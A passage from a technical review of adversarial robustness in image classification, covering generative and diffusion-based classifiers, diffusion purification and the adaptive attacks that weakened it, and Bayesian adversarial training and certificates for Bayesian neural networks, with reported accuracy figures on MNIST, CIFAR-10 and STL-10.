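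An ordinary classifier can base its answer on any pattern that separates the classes, including patterns people can't see. A generative classifier has to account for every pixel, so a faint trace of "dog" should count for little in a picture that otherwise looks like a cat. This isn't guaranteed, because Richardson and Weiss showed that even a classifier with exactly the right likelihoods can be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

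### One generator per digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, called their version analysis by synthesis. They trained a separate variational autoencoder on each of the ten digits. Part of a variational autoencoder is a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers, the code, into a picture. To classify an image, the system does the following for every digit:

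1. Try 8,000 random codes and keep the one with the best score. The score is high if the decoder's picture is close to the image and the code is not an unusual one.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Use the final score as an estimate of the log-likelihood.

A variational autoencoder normally has a second network that guesses the code directly. Schott and colleagues left it out at test time because an attacker could fool it. They also added a small constant to every class's score before normalising, so that an image that is very unlikely under all ten digits gets nearly equal probabilities for each.

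The design allows a lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter the system's answer. Suppose the closest 7 the system can draw is at an $L_2$ distance of 3 from the image, and the closest picture of any other digit is at a distance of 5. A change of length 0.9 can raise the first distance to at most 3.9 and lower the second to at least 4.1, so the system still answers 7 (ignoring the small term for unusual codes). The average bound on MNIST was 0.69. The bound is proven only if the search finds the closest picture, which Schott and colleagues assumed.

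An image counted as robust only if every attack in a large collection failed on it. The binary version of the model first rounds every pixel to black or white.

| Classifier | Clean | $L_2$ limit of 1.5 | $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
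| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The plain version did very well against two types of change that it had not trained on. Its 8% accuracy under the $L_\infty$ limit is less surprising given that changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a change with an $L_2$ length of 8.4. The binary version did much better under that limit, but so did an ordinary network with rounding, so most of the gain probably comes from the rounding.

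Schott and colleagues, who designed the system, reported all these figures themselves. The search over codes keeps an attacker from computing ordinary gradients, which they admitted might give their system an unfair advantage. To compensate, they estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need only the final label, and designed one attack specifically for this system. Many of the successful attacks produced digits that people would also find ambiguous, which is better evidence of robustness than the percentages alone. But a first attempt on CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on clean images.

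### Airplanes and frogs

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) tested a related but faster method they called deep Bayes, which uses ten sampled codes per class instead of a long search. Under PGD attacks on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, their four designs had between 2.3% and 29.7% accuracy, far below adversarial training.

Their designs classified fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they switched to the easier task of distinguishing airplanes from frogs. On images that every classifier in the study had labelled correctly, the best design had 83.9% accuracy under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ (about 13/255), and the others had about 68%. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a version of PGD with momentum reduced the best design's accuracy to 37.6%. Attacks that don't use gradients were less effective than PGD, so the usual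 signs of gradient masking were absent.

Refusing unlikely images worked less well on photographs. The detector missed attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ even though people could see the changes. The attackers in the main tests didn't know about the detector. When Li and colleagues attacked the classifier and detector together, the attack evaded the detector more often but fooled the classifier less often.

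For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, applying the method to the inner features of an ordinary network instead of to pixels brought clean accuracy to about 90% and made the network more robust. But a model of the features doesn't have to account for every pixel, and an attacker can still manipulate the network that computes those features.

### Why likelihood failed on photographs

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, used flow models, which can compute an image's likelihood exactly. The best of these classifiers was 99.3% accurate on MNIST and 84.0% on CIFAR-10. They then used a gradient-free attack to search for images that the classifier would mislabel but still rate as likely. The attack started from a real image of the wrong class and moved towards the original, passing only through images that the system accepted and mislabelled.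 It never succeeded within an $L_2$ distance of 1.5 on MNIST, but always succeeded within 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

The attack could do this because the CIFAR-10 model had no gap between classes. When Fetaya and colleagues blended two photographs of different things, the blends were on average slightly more likely under the model than the real photographs, and the detector accepted all of them. The detector already rejected 21% of real test images, so a stricter threshold would have helped little. On MNIST, blends of two digits were far less likely than real digits.

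The size of the likelihood explains much of this. At about 3.5 bits per value, a description of a CIFAR-10 image takes nearly 11,000 bits, and knowing which of ten classes the image belongs to can save at most 3.3 of them. A model trained only to maximise likelihood therefore gains almost nothing by learning the classes. Without an extra penalty for wrong labels, the flow model was only 56.8% accurate on CIFAR-10.

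Refusing unlikely images has the same problem. If the right class is a million times more probable than the wrong one, the image's log-likelihoods under the two classes differ by only about 20 bits. The log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs differ by much more than that, so a picture of a dog with the label "cat" doesn't stand out as unlikely.

To test whether the amount of irrelevant detail was the cause, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with pieces of CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier was still 98% accurate, but it again assigned blends of two images as high a likelihood as real ones. Success on plain digits is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs, even when the classes are equally easy to tell apart.

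They also proved that a nearly perfect model can have adversarial examples that no likelihood threshold will catch. With numbers chosen here for illustration, their construction in 500 dimensions works like this:

1. Half of the data belong to class A. Of these, 99.9% lie in a thin shell at distances between 1 and 1.1 from the centre, and 0.1% lie in the ball inside it.
2. Class B lies almost entirely further out, but 0.001% of it is in the same ball. A point in the ball therefore belongs to A with a probability of 99%.
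3. The model is exactly right about B, but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell. In 500 dimensions the ball takes up only about $2\times10^{-21}$ of their joint volume, so the model expects practically no A there and confidently labels every point in the ball "B".
4. An attacker moves a point of A from the shell into the ball, a distance of at most 0.1. The point still belongs to A, the label changes to "B", and the point's likelihood rises by a factor of more than $10^{15}$.

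The model is wrong about only 0.1% of class A, yet nearly every point of A has an adversarial example close by. Nobody knows whether the distribution of photographs has this shape, but the example rules out a general proof that a good enough model of the data can always detect attacks.

### Denoising error in place of likelihood

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, gave generative classifiers a second chance. In training, the network receives an image with added noise, the noise level and the class, and has to predict the noise. If the picture shows a cat, the prediction should be better with the class "cat" than with "dog". The average error also has a mathematical connection to the likelihood:

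$$\log p(x\mid y)\;\ge\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\big]+C.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level, and $C$ is a small constant. A low error therefore guarantees a high likelihood.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, classify an image in four steps:

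1. Add noise to the image at one noise level.
2. Predict the noise once for each class, and measure the squared error of each prediction.
3. Repeat for the other noise levels and average the errors for each class.
4. Treat the negative average as the log-likelihood and apply Bayes' rule.

If the average error is 5 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and both classes are equally common, the probability of "cat" is $e^{-5}/(e^{-5}+e^{-7})$, or 88%. This figure is exact only if the gap between the two sides of the inequality is the same for both classes, and nobody can check that directly.

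With 10 classes and 1,000 noise levels, classifying one image takes 10,000 runs of the network, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require a million. Chen and colleagues changed the network's last layer to predict the noise for all classes at once, so the number of runs no longer depends on the number of classes, but this requires more training. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the amount of computation diffusion classifiers need still limits their practical use and full testing on ImageNet.

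The full system adds a step before classification, which Chen and colleagues call likelihood maximisation. This step changes the received image five times to make it more probable under the diffusion model. It uses no label and keeps the result within 8/255 of the received image. The table shows their own measurements on 512 CIFAR-10 test images.

| System | Clean | $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 | $L_2$ limit of 0.5 |
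|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Diffusion classifier after likelihood maximisation | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Ordinary network after likelihood maximisation | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |

The full system scores 75.67%, about two percentage points above the best network on RobustBench. This difference is no larger than the standard error for 512 images, and the two scores were measured under different attacks.

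The diffusion classifier on its own is easy to attack, because its gradients hardly vary from one run to the next and AutoAttack can use them directly. It still kept 36% accuracy under attack without any training on attacked images, while three older generative classifiers kept 0%, 0% and 8% in the same tests.

The other 40 points come from likelihood maximisation, which is much harder to attack. Computing an exact gradient through it takes second derivatives and a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues used BPDA and treated the step as if it left the image unchanged. They could compare BPDA with the exact gradient only for a version that changed the image once instead of five times. Accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under BPDA. This is reassuring for one change, but BPDA's errors could build up over five.

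Chen and colleagues also report that robustness improved greatly when each step used one random noise level instead of all of them. They attribute this to the added randomness, but a weaker attack would produce the same improvement. In their favour, the gradients of likelihood maximisation were far less random than those of earlier purification methods.

Two of their other results are weaker evidence than they appear. An ideal diffusion classifier was 100% robust, but "ideal" here means that the model was fitted to both the training and test images. It therefore mostly compared an attacked image with its own original, which was at most 8/255 away. The trained diffusion classifier was 93.55% accurate both on clean images and under an attack that shifts pixels slightly. Either it is immune to such shifts or the attack wasn't suited to it, and Chen and colleagues don't report whether a larger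 shift would have succeeded.

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published an adaptive attack on the full system.

### A certificate for the diffusion classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), much of the same group, then proved in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change only gradually as the image changes. The proof relies on averaging over noise and on the network's outputs staying within a fixed range, so it would also hold for a bad model of images. The proof can't certify an $L_2$ radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius was only 0.156.

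Randomized smoothing gave larger certified radii. It needs a classifier that works on noisy images, so Chen and colleagues derived a version of the likelihood bound for images that are already noisy. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was 82.2% at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. The results at the smaller radii were very good, but a radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against $L_\infty$ changes only up to about 2.3/255.

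Each image can take up to 100 million runs of the network, because each of 10,000 noisy copies needs a prediction for 10 classes at up to 1,000 noise levels (the paper gives a figure of a billion). A search that quickly drops unlikely classes made a test on ImageNet possible, though only with 64-by-64-pixel images and 1,000 noisy copies. The method reached 54.4% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 32.8%, in a setting where clean accuracy was 43.5%.

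### Purification as a guess at the clean image

Purification applies Bayes' rule to a different unknown. Instead of asking which class produced the image, it asks which clean image $x$ lies behind the observed image $x'$:

$$p(x\mid x')\propto p(x'\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The generative model supplies $p(x)$, and an ordinary classifier labels an image drawn from this distribution. The best-known version, DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*), adds Gaussian noise to the observed image and then removes it with a diffusion model. If the diffusion model were perfect, the result would be a random draw from all clean images that could have produced the noisy one, each with its correct probability.

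But those probabilities rest on the assumption that the clean and noisy images differ only by Gaussian noise, and an attacker's change isn't Gaussian noise. A full Bayesian treatment would also model the attacker. Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that adding more noise makes the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images harder to tell apart, but too much noise destroys the images' content.

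Noise hides an attack less well than the noise's size suggests. On a small colour photograph, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a typical $L_2$ length of about 14, while a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of 1.74. But the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25 along the direction of the attack, so the attack shifts the noisy image by about seven standard deviations. Purification therefore depends on the diffusion model to remove this unnatural shift.

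Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests suggest that the diffusion model removes only part of the attacker's change to an image. The attacked images didn't make the model produce a picture of another class, but what remained of the change fooled the ordinary classifier that came next.

### From 71% to about 45%

In the original tests, DiffPure kept 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255, about as much as the best adversarially trained networks of the time. This result was hard to check. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, attributed the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and the randomness of purification. For one 2 GB model, computing an exact gradient through only five denoising steps needs up to 25 GB of memory, according to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based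 Purification* (2025).

Nie and colleagues had avoided this with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate images while computing the gradient instead of storing them. Chen and colleagues found this method inadequate for measuring robustness and used gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest exactly. With 200 steps of PGD and gradients averaged over ten random runs, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 44.53%. Under an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, accuracy fell much less, from 80.60% to 75.59%.

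*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purification method, reports nearly the same $L_\infty$ figure, 45.83%, with 20 random runs per step. Two groups therefore report about 45%, close to the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the adversarially trained network of 2017. Lee and Kim also found that PGD with repeated sampling broke diffusion-based purification more effectively than AutoAttack did. The choice of attack can even reverse a ranking, as in *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), where purification looked better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with repeated sampling.

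Even 45% may be too high. In a small test in *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion-based purification defence started with 64 correctly labelled images. After 100 PGD steps, the worst-case estimate of its accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. The attack took two days on two large graphics processors. Purification sometimes causes errors on clean images too, so the attack may not have caused every failure. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) also used exact gradients to find weaknesses that approximate gradients had missed. It adds that researchers often control the randomness too loosely, although results can vary substantially between runs.

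DiffPure does even worse against attacks that aren't confined to a norm ball. DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, makes smooth, large-scale changes to an image, limited by how different the image looks rather than by a norm. These changes resemble natural variation, so denoisers have trouble removing them. *TARO* (2026), which introduces a new purification method, reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while its own method kept 90.1%. The 90.1% is a first measurement by the method's designers, as DiffPure's 71% was.

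### Where the remaining robustness comes from

DiffPure's original accuracy of 71% under attack can be roughly divided by source. Better attacks removed about 26 points, so those came from the difficulty of running the attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) fixed the random choices, so that the attacker faced the same purification as the final test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 24%, compared with earlier reports of close to 70%. If these tests can be combined, about 21 of the remaining 45 points depend on randomness and about 24 on the diffusion model and classifier. The set-ups differed, so the split could easily be off by several points, and a stronger attack could lower the last figure further.

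Fresh randomness is a legitimate defence, but it helps much less if the attacker can try again. If an attacked image fools the system in 30% of random runs, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The diffusion classifier on its own gives the clearest evidence that a generative model can itself contribute to robustness, because it kept 36% with almost no randomness in its gradients. Bayes' rule can't be the whole reason, because the three older generative classifiers did so badly. Averaging over many noise levels, which smooths the classifier's response, probably explains part of the difference. The source of the other 40 points in the full system is still unclear. An exact attack on all five steps of likelihood maximisation would help to settle this, and it may now be practical, since Du and colleagues use memory-saving methods on longer chains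 of purification.

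## Bayesian training against attacks, and certificates for Bayesian networks

BNNs trained only on clean images had almost no protection once Feng and colleagues attacked them correctly. Other groups did not expect Bayesian inference alone to provide robustness. They either included attacks in the inference, so that the posterior favours weights that also classify attacked images well, or tried to prove how much of a trained network's posterior is safe.

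### A learner and an attacker who take turns

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, objected that ordinary adversarial training prepares a network for a single worst case, so a stronger attack may still succeed. They used a probability distribution over attacked training sets instead. Their algorithm alternates between two random draws. Given the weights $\theta$, the attacker draws an attacked training set $\tilde D$, and given $\tilde D$, the learner draws new weights:

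$$p(\tilde D\mid\theta,D)\propto e^{L(\tilde D,\theta)-\alpha\,c(\tilde D,D)},\qquad p(\theta\mid\tilde D)\propto e^{-L(\tilde D,\theta)}\,p(\theta).$$

$L$ is the loss, $c$ is the cost of changing the data, and $\alpha$ sets how much that cost matters. The attacker prefers data that give a high loss, and the learner prefers weights that give a low one.

This resembles Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample two unknowns by redrawing each in turn given the other. Gibbs sampling requires both redrawing rules to come from one joint distribution, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) proves that these two rules don't.

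A small case shows the conflict. Suppose there are two settings of the weights, A and B, and two attacked training sets, 1 and 2. A has a loss of 0 on set 1 and 1 on set 2, and B has the reverse. Ignoring the prior and the cost, the learner picks the setting that fits the current data with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. Any joint distribution that obeys the learner's rule therefore contains matching pairs 73% of the time. But the attacker picks the data that fit badly 73% of the time, which requires matching pairs to occur only 27% of the time. No distribution can do both. (The rules could agree only if the loss were a sum of one part that depends on the data and another that depends on the weights, and then training would be pointless.)

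So the algorithm does not sample from a posterior. It may still train a good classifier, but Arce and colleagues take no position on that. Xi'an's 2018 blog post *Bayesian GANs* had shown that a similar alternating scheme for image generators never converges. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018) called its Bayesian treatment the same as that scheme's and asked which distribution the algorithm was supposed to reach. On FashionMNIST and traffic signs, the same reviewer judged the method slightly better than competing methods, and another noted that it was slightly worse at small perturbation limits.

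### Adversarial training with uncertain weights

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, kept the worst case and made the weights uncertain. Each weight has a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i,\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

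The minimum replaces each training image with the permitted version that the sampled networks classify worst on average. Without it, this would be ordinary variational inference. The last term keeps $q$ close to the prior. Liu and colleagues found this term too strong for small datasets and large networks, and allowed for a factor below 1 to weaken it. The method doubles the number of trained values, and each prediction averages 10 to 20 sampled networks.

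On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.035$ (about 9/255), the method had 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture. A BNN without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended network.

But the attack sampled one new network at each PGD step and followed only that network's gradient. Liu and colleagues expected the randomness to cancel over many steps, and found that 1,000 steps lowered accuracy little more than 20 did. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, averaged the gradient over several networks at each step. On STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes, this cut Adv-BNN's accuracy from 37.6% to 30.3%. He also tuned ordinary adversarial training and got 30.6%, so Adv-BNN no longer had an advantage.

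Zimmermann tested only STL-10, because of problems in the published code for the other datasets. His tuned network also had lower clean accuracy than Adv-BNN, at 53.9% compared with 59.9%. The original baseline had 63.2% clean accuracy and 27.4% accuracy under attack. Linear interpolation between the tuned network and the baseline gives about 28.5% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with Adv-BNN's clean accuracy. Adv-BNN may therefore have kept an advantage of a point or two at that limit, far less than the ten points first reported.

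### Networks that are pushed apart

A normal distribution around one set of weights covers only similar networks. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, suspected that this was why Adv-BNN gained so little. They trained several networks in parallel, using Stein variational gradient descent. Training updates each network to reduce its loss on attacked images, while a repulsive term pushes it away from networks with similar weights. Together, the networks approximate a posterior with several separate peaks.

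They added a condition that an attack shouldn't change the information gain, which is the mutual information that the Bayesian detectors used. The loss for one image is

$$L(x_{\text{adv}},y)+\lambda\,\big|I(x)-I(x_{\text{adv}})\big|,$$

where $I$ is the information gain. All networks could satisfy this condition by becoming identical, which is another reason for the repulsion.

The table shows accuracy on STL-10 in the three studies.

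| Method | Attack | Clean | $\varepsilon = 0.035$ | $\varepsilon = 0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Liu and colleagues) | PGD | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Adversarial training (tuned by Zimmermann) | PGD | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN | PGD, one network per step | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN | PGD, averaged gradients | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, also trained with averaged gradients | PGD, averaged gradients | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |
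| Repelled networks (Doan and colleagues) | PGD, averaged gradients | 63.6% | 36.6% | 19.4% |
| Repelled networks with matched information gain | PGD, averaged gradients | 64.3% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

The full method beats even the tuned baseline by almost 18 points at $\varepsilon = 0.035$, without losing clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 50.2% at the same limit, 19 points above ordinary adversarial training. These would be large gains if they held up, but no independent group seems to have tested them with an adaptive attack.

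There are several reasons for caution. The attack averages the gradients of the separate networks' losses, a weakness that Feng and colleagues also found in the attacks by Carbone and colleagues. The individual networks also appear to have little robustness. When Doan and colleagues attacked one network at a time at $\varepsilon = 0.015$, its accuracy fell to 0%, though the other networks still labelled most of the attacked images correctly. The protection therefore works only if no single change to an image fools most of the networks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, one of which had also trained several networks to differ from each other.

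To check for gradient masking, Doan and colleagues ran Square, the random-search attack from AutoAttack. Their network kept 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square and 50.2% under PGD, which they took as a sign that the gradients worked. But Square beating PGD is only one possible sign of masking, so its absence doesn't rule masking out. The gap is also wide enough to suggest that Square itself worked badly, which can happen when the score changes at random.

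The theorem in the title also promises less than it seems to. It limits the difference between the error rates on clean images and on a given set of attacked images:

$$|R_{\text{adv}}-R|\le 1-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r-\lambda|\Delta I|}\big].$$

Here $r$ is higher when the predictions before and after the attack agree, and $\Delta I$ is the difference in information gain. Setting $\lambda$ to zero makes the right-hand side smaller, so the bound is tightest without the information-gain term. The theorem therefore can't explain why matching the information gain helped. The attacked images come from PGD, and a stronger attack could produce a larger difference than the one calculated.

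### The attacker as a random channel

Arce and colleagues model the attacker as a channel $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$, a probability distribution over the images $x'$ that the system may receive when the clean image is $x$. The channel can depend on the weights $\theta$, because the attacker may know them. It can be plain noise, a standard attack with random settings, a mixture of attacks, or a second neural network trained to produce attacks.

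Two earlier works used similar ideas. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, put probability distributions on an attack's step size and number of steps. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024) added random noise to each PGD step, so that the attack samples harmful changes instead of searching for the single worst one.

The reactive defence leaves training alone and works backward from the received image. For each sampled network, it infers which clean images could lie behind $x'$ and averages the predictions for them:

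$$p(y\mid x',D)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid x',\theta}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big],\qquad p(x\mid x',\theta)\propto p(x'\mid x,\theta)\,p(x).$$

Purification methods such as DiffPure usually pass one cleaned image to the classifier, whereas this formula keeps a whole distribution over possible clean images. In their experiments, Arce and colleagues used stored training images in place of a generative model for $p(x)$. If the only candidates are a stored cat image and a stored dog image, and the channel is three times as likely to produce $x'$ from the cat as from the dog, the prediction for the cat image gets a weight of 75% and the prediction for the dog image 25%. A second version also gives more weight to sampled networks that explain the received image better.

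The proactive defence changes the likelihood used in training. A network earns credit for the probability it gives the true label after an attack, averaged over the channel:

$$p(y\mid x,\theta)=\int p(y\mid x',\theta)\,p(x'\mid x,\theta)\,dx'.$$

Combining this likelihood with a prior gives a robust posterior, which then makes predictions as quickly as that of any other BNN.

### Two familiar defences as special cases

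Adversarial training follows from the proactive defence in three steps:

1. Let the channel always return the worst image $x_i^*$ in the norm ball around training image $x_i$.
2. The log-posterior becomes $\log p(\theta)+\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i^*,\theta)$, up to a constant.
3. Choose a flat prior and keep only the most probable weights. Maximising the sum is then the same as minimising the total worst-case loss, which is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues.

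Randomized smoothing follows from the reactive defence. The channel adds Gaussian noise, every possible pixel pattern has the same prior probability, and a single most probable setting replaces the posterior over weights. The normal density depends only on the distance between $x$ and $x'$, so the clean image has a normal distribution centred on the received one. The defence then averages the classifier's predictions over noisy copies of $x'$. (The certificate of Cohen and colleagues counts votes, so its formula doesn't carry over unchanged to averaged probabilities.)

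The uniform prior in this derivation is an odd assumption because it makes static as plausible a clean image as a photograph. Using a denoiser trained on photographs would correct this.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Arce and colleagues tested image classification only on MNIST, with a small convolutional BNN. The table shows results under 50-step PGD at an $L_2$ limit of 2. The mixture channel adds only noise to 40% of the training images, and applies both noise and one-step attacks with three different losses to the rest. The last two columns give the average negative log-likelihood of the true label, where lower is better. A model that gave every digit a probability of 10% would score 2.30.

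| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Loss, clean | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN without a defence | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Proactive, one-step attacks with noise | 96% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Proactive, mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Proactive, attacks from a second network | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
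| Reactive, with updated network weights | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Reactive, with equal network weights | 87% | 77% | 10.18 | 10.71 |

The proactive defences greatly improve on the undefended BNN. The comparison with adversarial training is much less useful, because the baseline was trained on one-step attacks, which can leave a network with almost no resistance to PGD. The best proactive versions also used one-step attacks, but added noise to them, as the non-Bayesian method N-FGSM does to make training more effective. The jump from 14% to 67% may therefore come from the noise. A network trained on multi-step PGD would have been a better baseline.

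The losses also reflect calibration, one of the main attractions of Bayesian methods. The mixture version assigns sensible probabilities on clean images, but under attack even its loss of 2.88 is worse than it would be if all ten digits were given equal probability. Both reactive versions do worse than equal probabilities even on clean images. Most of their labels there are right, so they must assign extremely high probabilities to the wrong ones.

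The reactive defence is also slow. Classifying one digit took 2,470 milliseconds instead of 1.6, although the system used only five sampled networks and 100 training images. Arce and colleagues admit that it needs a lot of time and memory, and treat it as a proof of concept. They don't report whether the attacks took into account the defence's weighting of stored images, so the 81% is weak evidence of robustness. Training the mixture version took about twice as long per batch as ordinary training.

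### Attackers outside the assumed distribution

The channel describes how attacks are distributed, but a real attacker can choose one that works. Suppose there are 100 equally likely attacks on an image, and a network gives the true label a probability of 1 under 99 of them and one in a million under the last. Its average probability is 0.99, so its log-likelihood is −0.01, close to a perfect network's 0, even though an attacker would use the last attack every time.

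In practice, Arce and colleagues maximise a simpler lower bound, which averages the logarithms instead. In this case it gives −0.14, a heavier penalty for the weakness, though adversarial training would assign the full −13.8. The average is a good objective if attacks arrive at random, but it penalises weaknesses too lightly if an attacker searches for them.

The reactive defence can also become confident in a wrong answer if it assumes the wrong channel. Suppose there are only two possible clean images, a cat at position 0 on a line and a dog at position 4, and the defence assumes that the channel adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker moves the cat to 2.5. The defence calculates that the dog is 7.4 times as likely to be the source and reports an 88% probability of "dog". If it had assumed that the attacker could move an image to any point within a distance of 3 with equal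 probability, it would have reported 50%. Both calculations are exact, so the accuracy of the reported probability depends on how well the assumed channel matches the attack.

Some protection carried over to attacks outside the channel. The mixture version was trained on one-step attacks at a limit of 1 and kept 70% accuracy under 50-step PGD at a limit of 2. However, both limits are in the $L_2$ norm, and the tests included no rotations, stickers or changes limited in another norm. A developer can add such attacks to the mixture, but an attack that makes up 1% of the mixture contributes only 1% of the training signal.

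### Counting safe networks

A certificate for a BNN must account for a distribution of weights. One option is to find the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe, meaning that no change to a given image within the limit makes the network mislabel it.

In "Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks" (2019), Luca Cardelli and colleagues estimated this probability by drawing networks from the posterior and checking what fraction were safe. By a standard inequality, 738 networks are enough, whatever their size, to estimate the probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But if the check is an attack instead of a proof, a better attack might fool some of the networks counted as safe.

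Matthew Wicker and colleagues replaced the sampling estimate with a proven lower bound in "Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks" (2020). Their method looks for whole regions of safe weights:

1. Draw one setting of the weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by giving each weight a small interval.
3. Carry the norm ball and the box through the network together, using interval bounds that hold for every permitted image and every setting in the box.
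4. If the true class still wins in the worst case, every network in the box is safe. Otherwise, discard the box.
5. Repeat, make sure that the boxes don't overlap, and add up their posterior probabilities.

For example, a classifier might compute the score $s = wx + b$ and return "cat" if $s$ is positive. The posterior for $w$ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and the posterior for $b$ is normal with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The input is $x = 1$, and an attacker may change it by 0.1.

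In one box, $w$ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and $b$ from −0.7 to −0.3. The lowest possible score is $0.8\times0.9-0.7 = 0.02$, so the whole box is safe. It covers one standard deviation either side of the mean for $w$ and two for $b$, so its probability is $0.683\times0.954$, or 65%. A second box, with $w$ from 1.2 to 1.6 and $b$ from −1 to 0, has a lowest score of 0.08 and adds 16%. At least 81% of networks are therefore safe. The true figure is about 97%, and adding more boxes would bring the bound closer to it.

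Adding boxes gets much harder as the number of weights grows. If each of a million independent weights may vary by three standard deviations either side of its mean, the box contains less than one part in $10^{1000}$ of the posterior. With five standard deviations it contains 56%, but the wider intervals make the worst-case check in step 3 harder to pass. The method therefore works best when the posterior is narrow, with all the networks nearly alike. Wicker and colleagues certified networks with millions of weights, on MNIST and on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. Their calculation uses a variational approximation, so the guarantee applies to the approximation and not to the exact posterior.

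### Certifying the averaged prediction

A high probability of safety doesn't guarantee that a BNN's average prediction is right. Suppose 60% of the networks are safe but give "cat" a probability of only 51%, while an attack makes the other 40% give it 0%. The average is 31%, so the BNN predicts "dog".

Conversely, the average can be safe even when no single network is. If ten equally probable networks each have one adversarial example, all in different places, at least nine of them are right on any input the attacker chooses, so the average can be safe everywhere. Proposals such as that of Doan and colleagues rely on this kind of protection, which the probability of safety does not measure.

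To certify the average, one can multiply the lowest probability of the true class in each box by the box's share of the posterior, add the results, and count everything outside the boxes as zero. In the two-weight example, if the score passes through the usual logistic function, the lowest probabilities are 50.5% and 52.0%. The total is only 41%, so the proof fails, although the true average never falls below about 60%.

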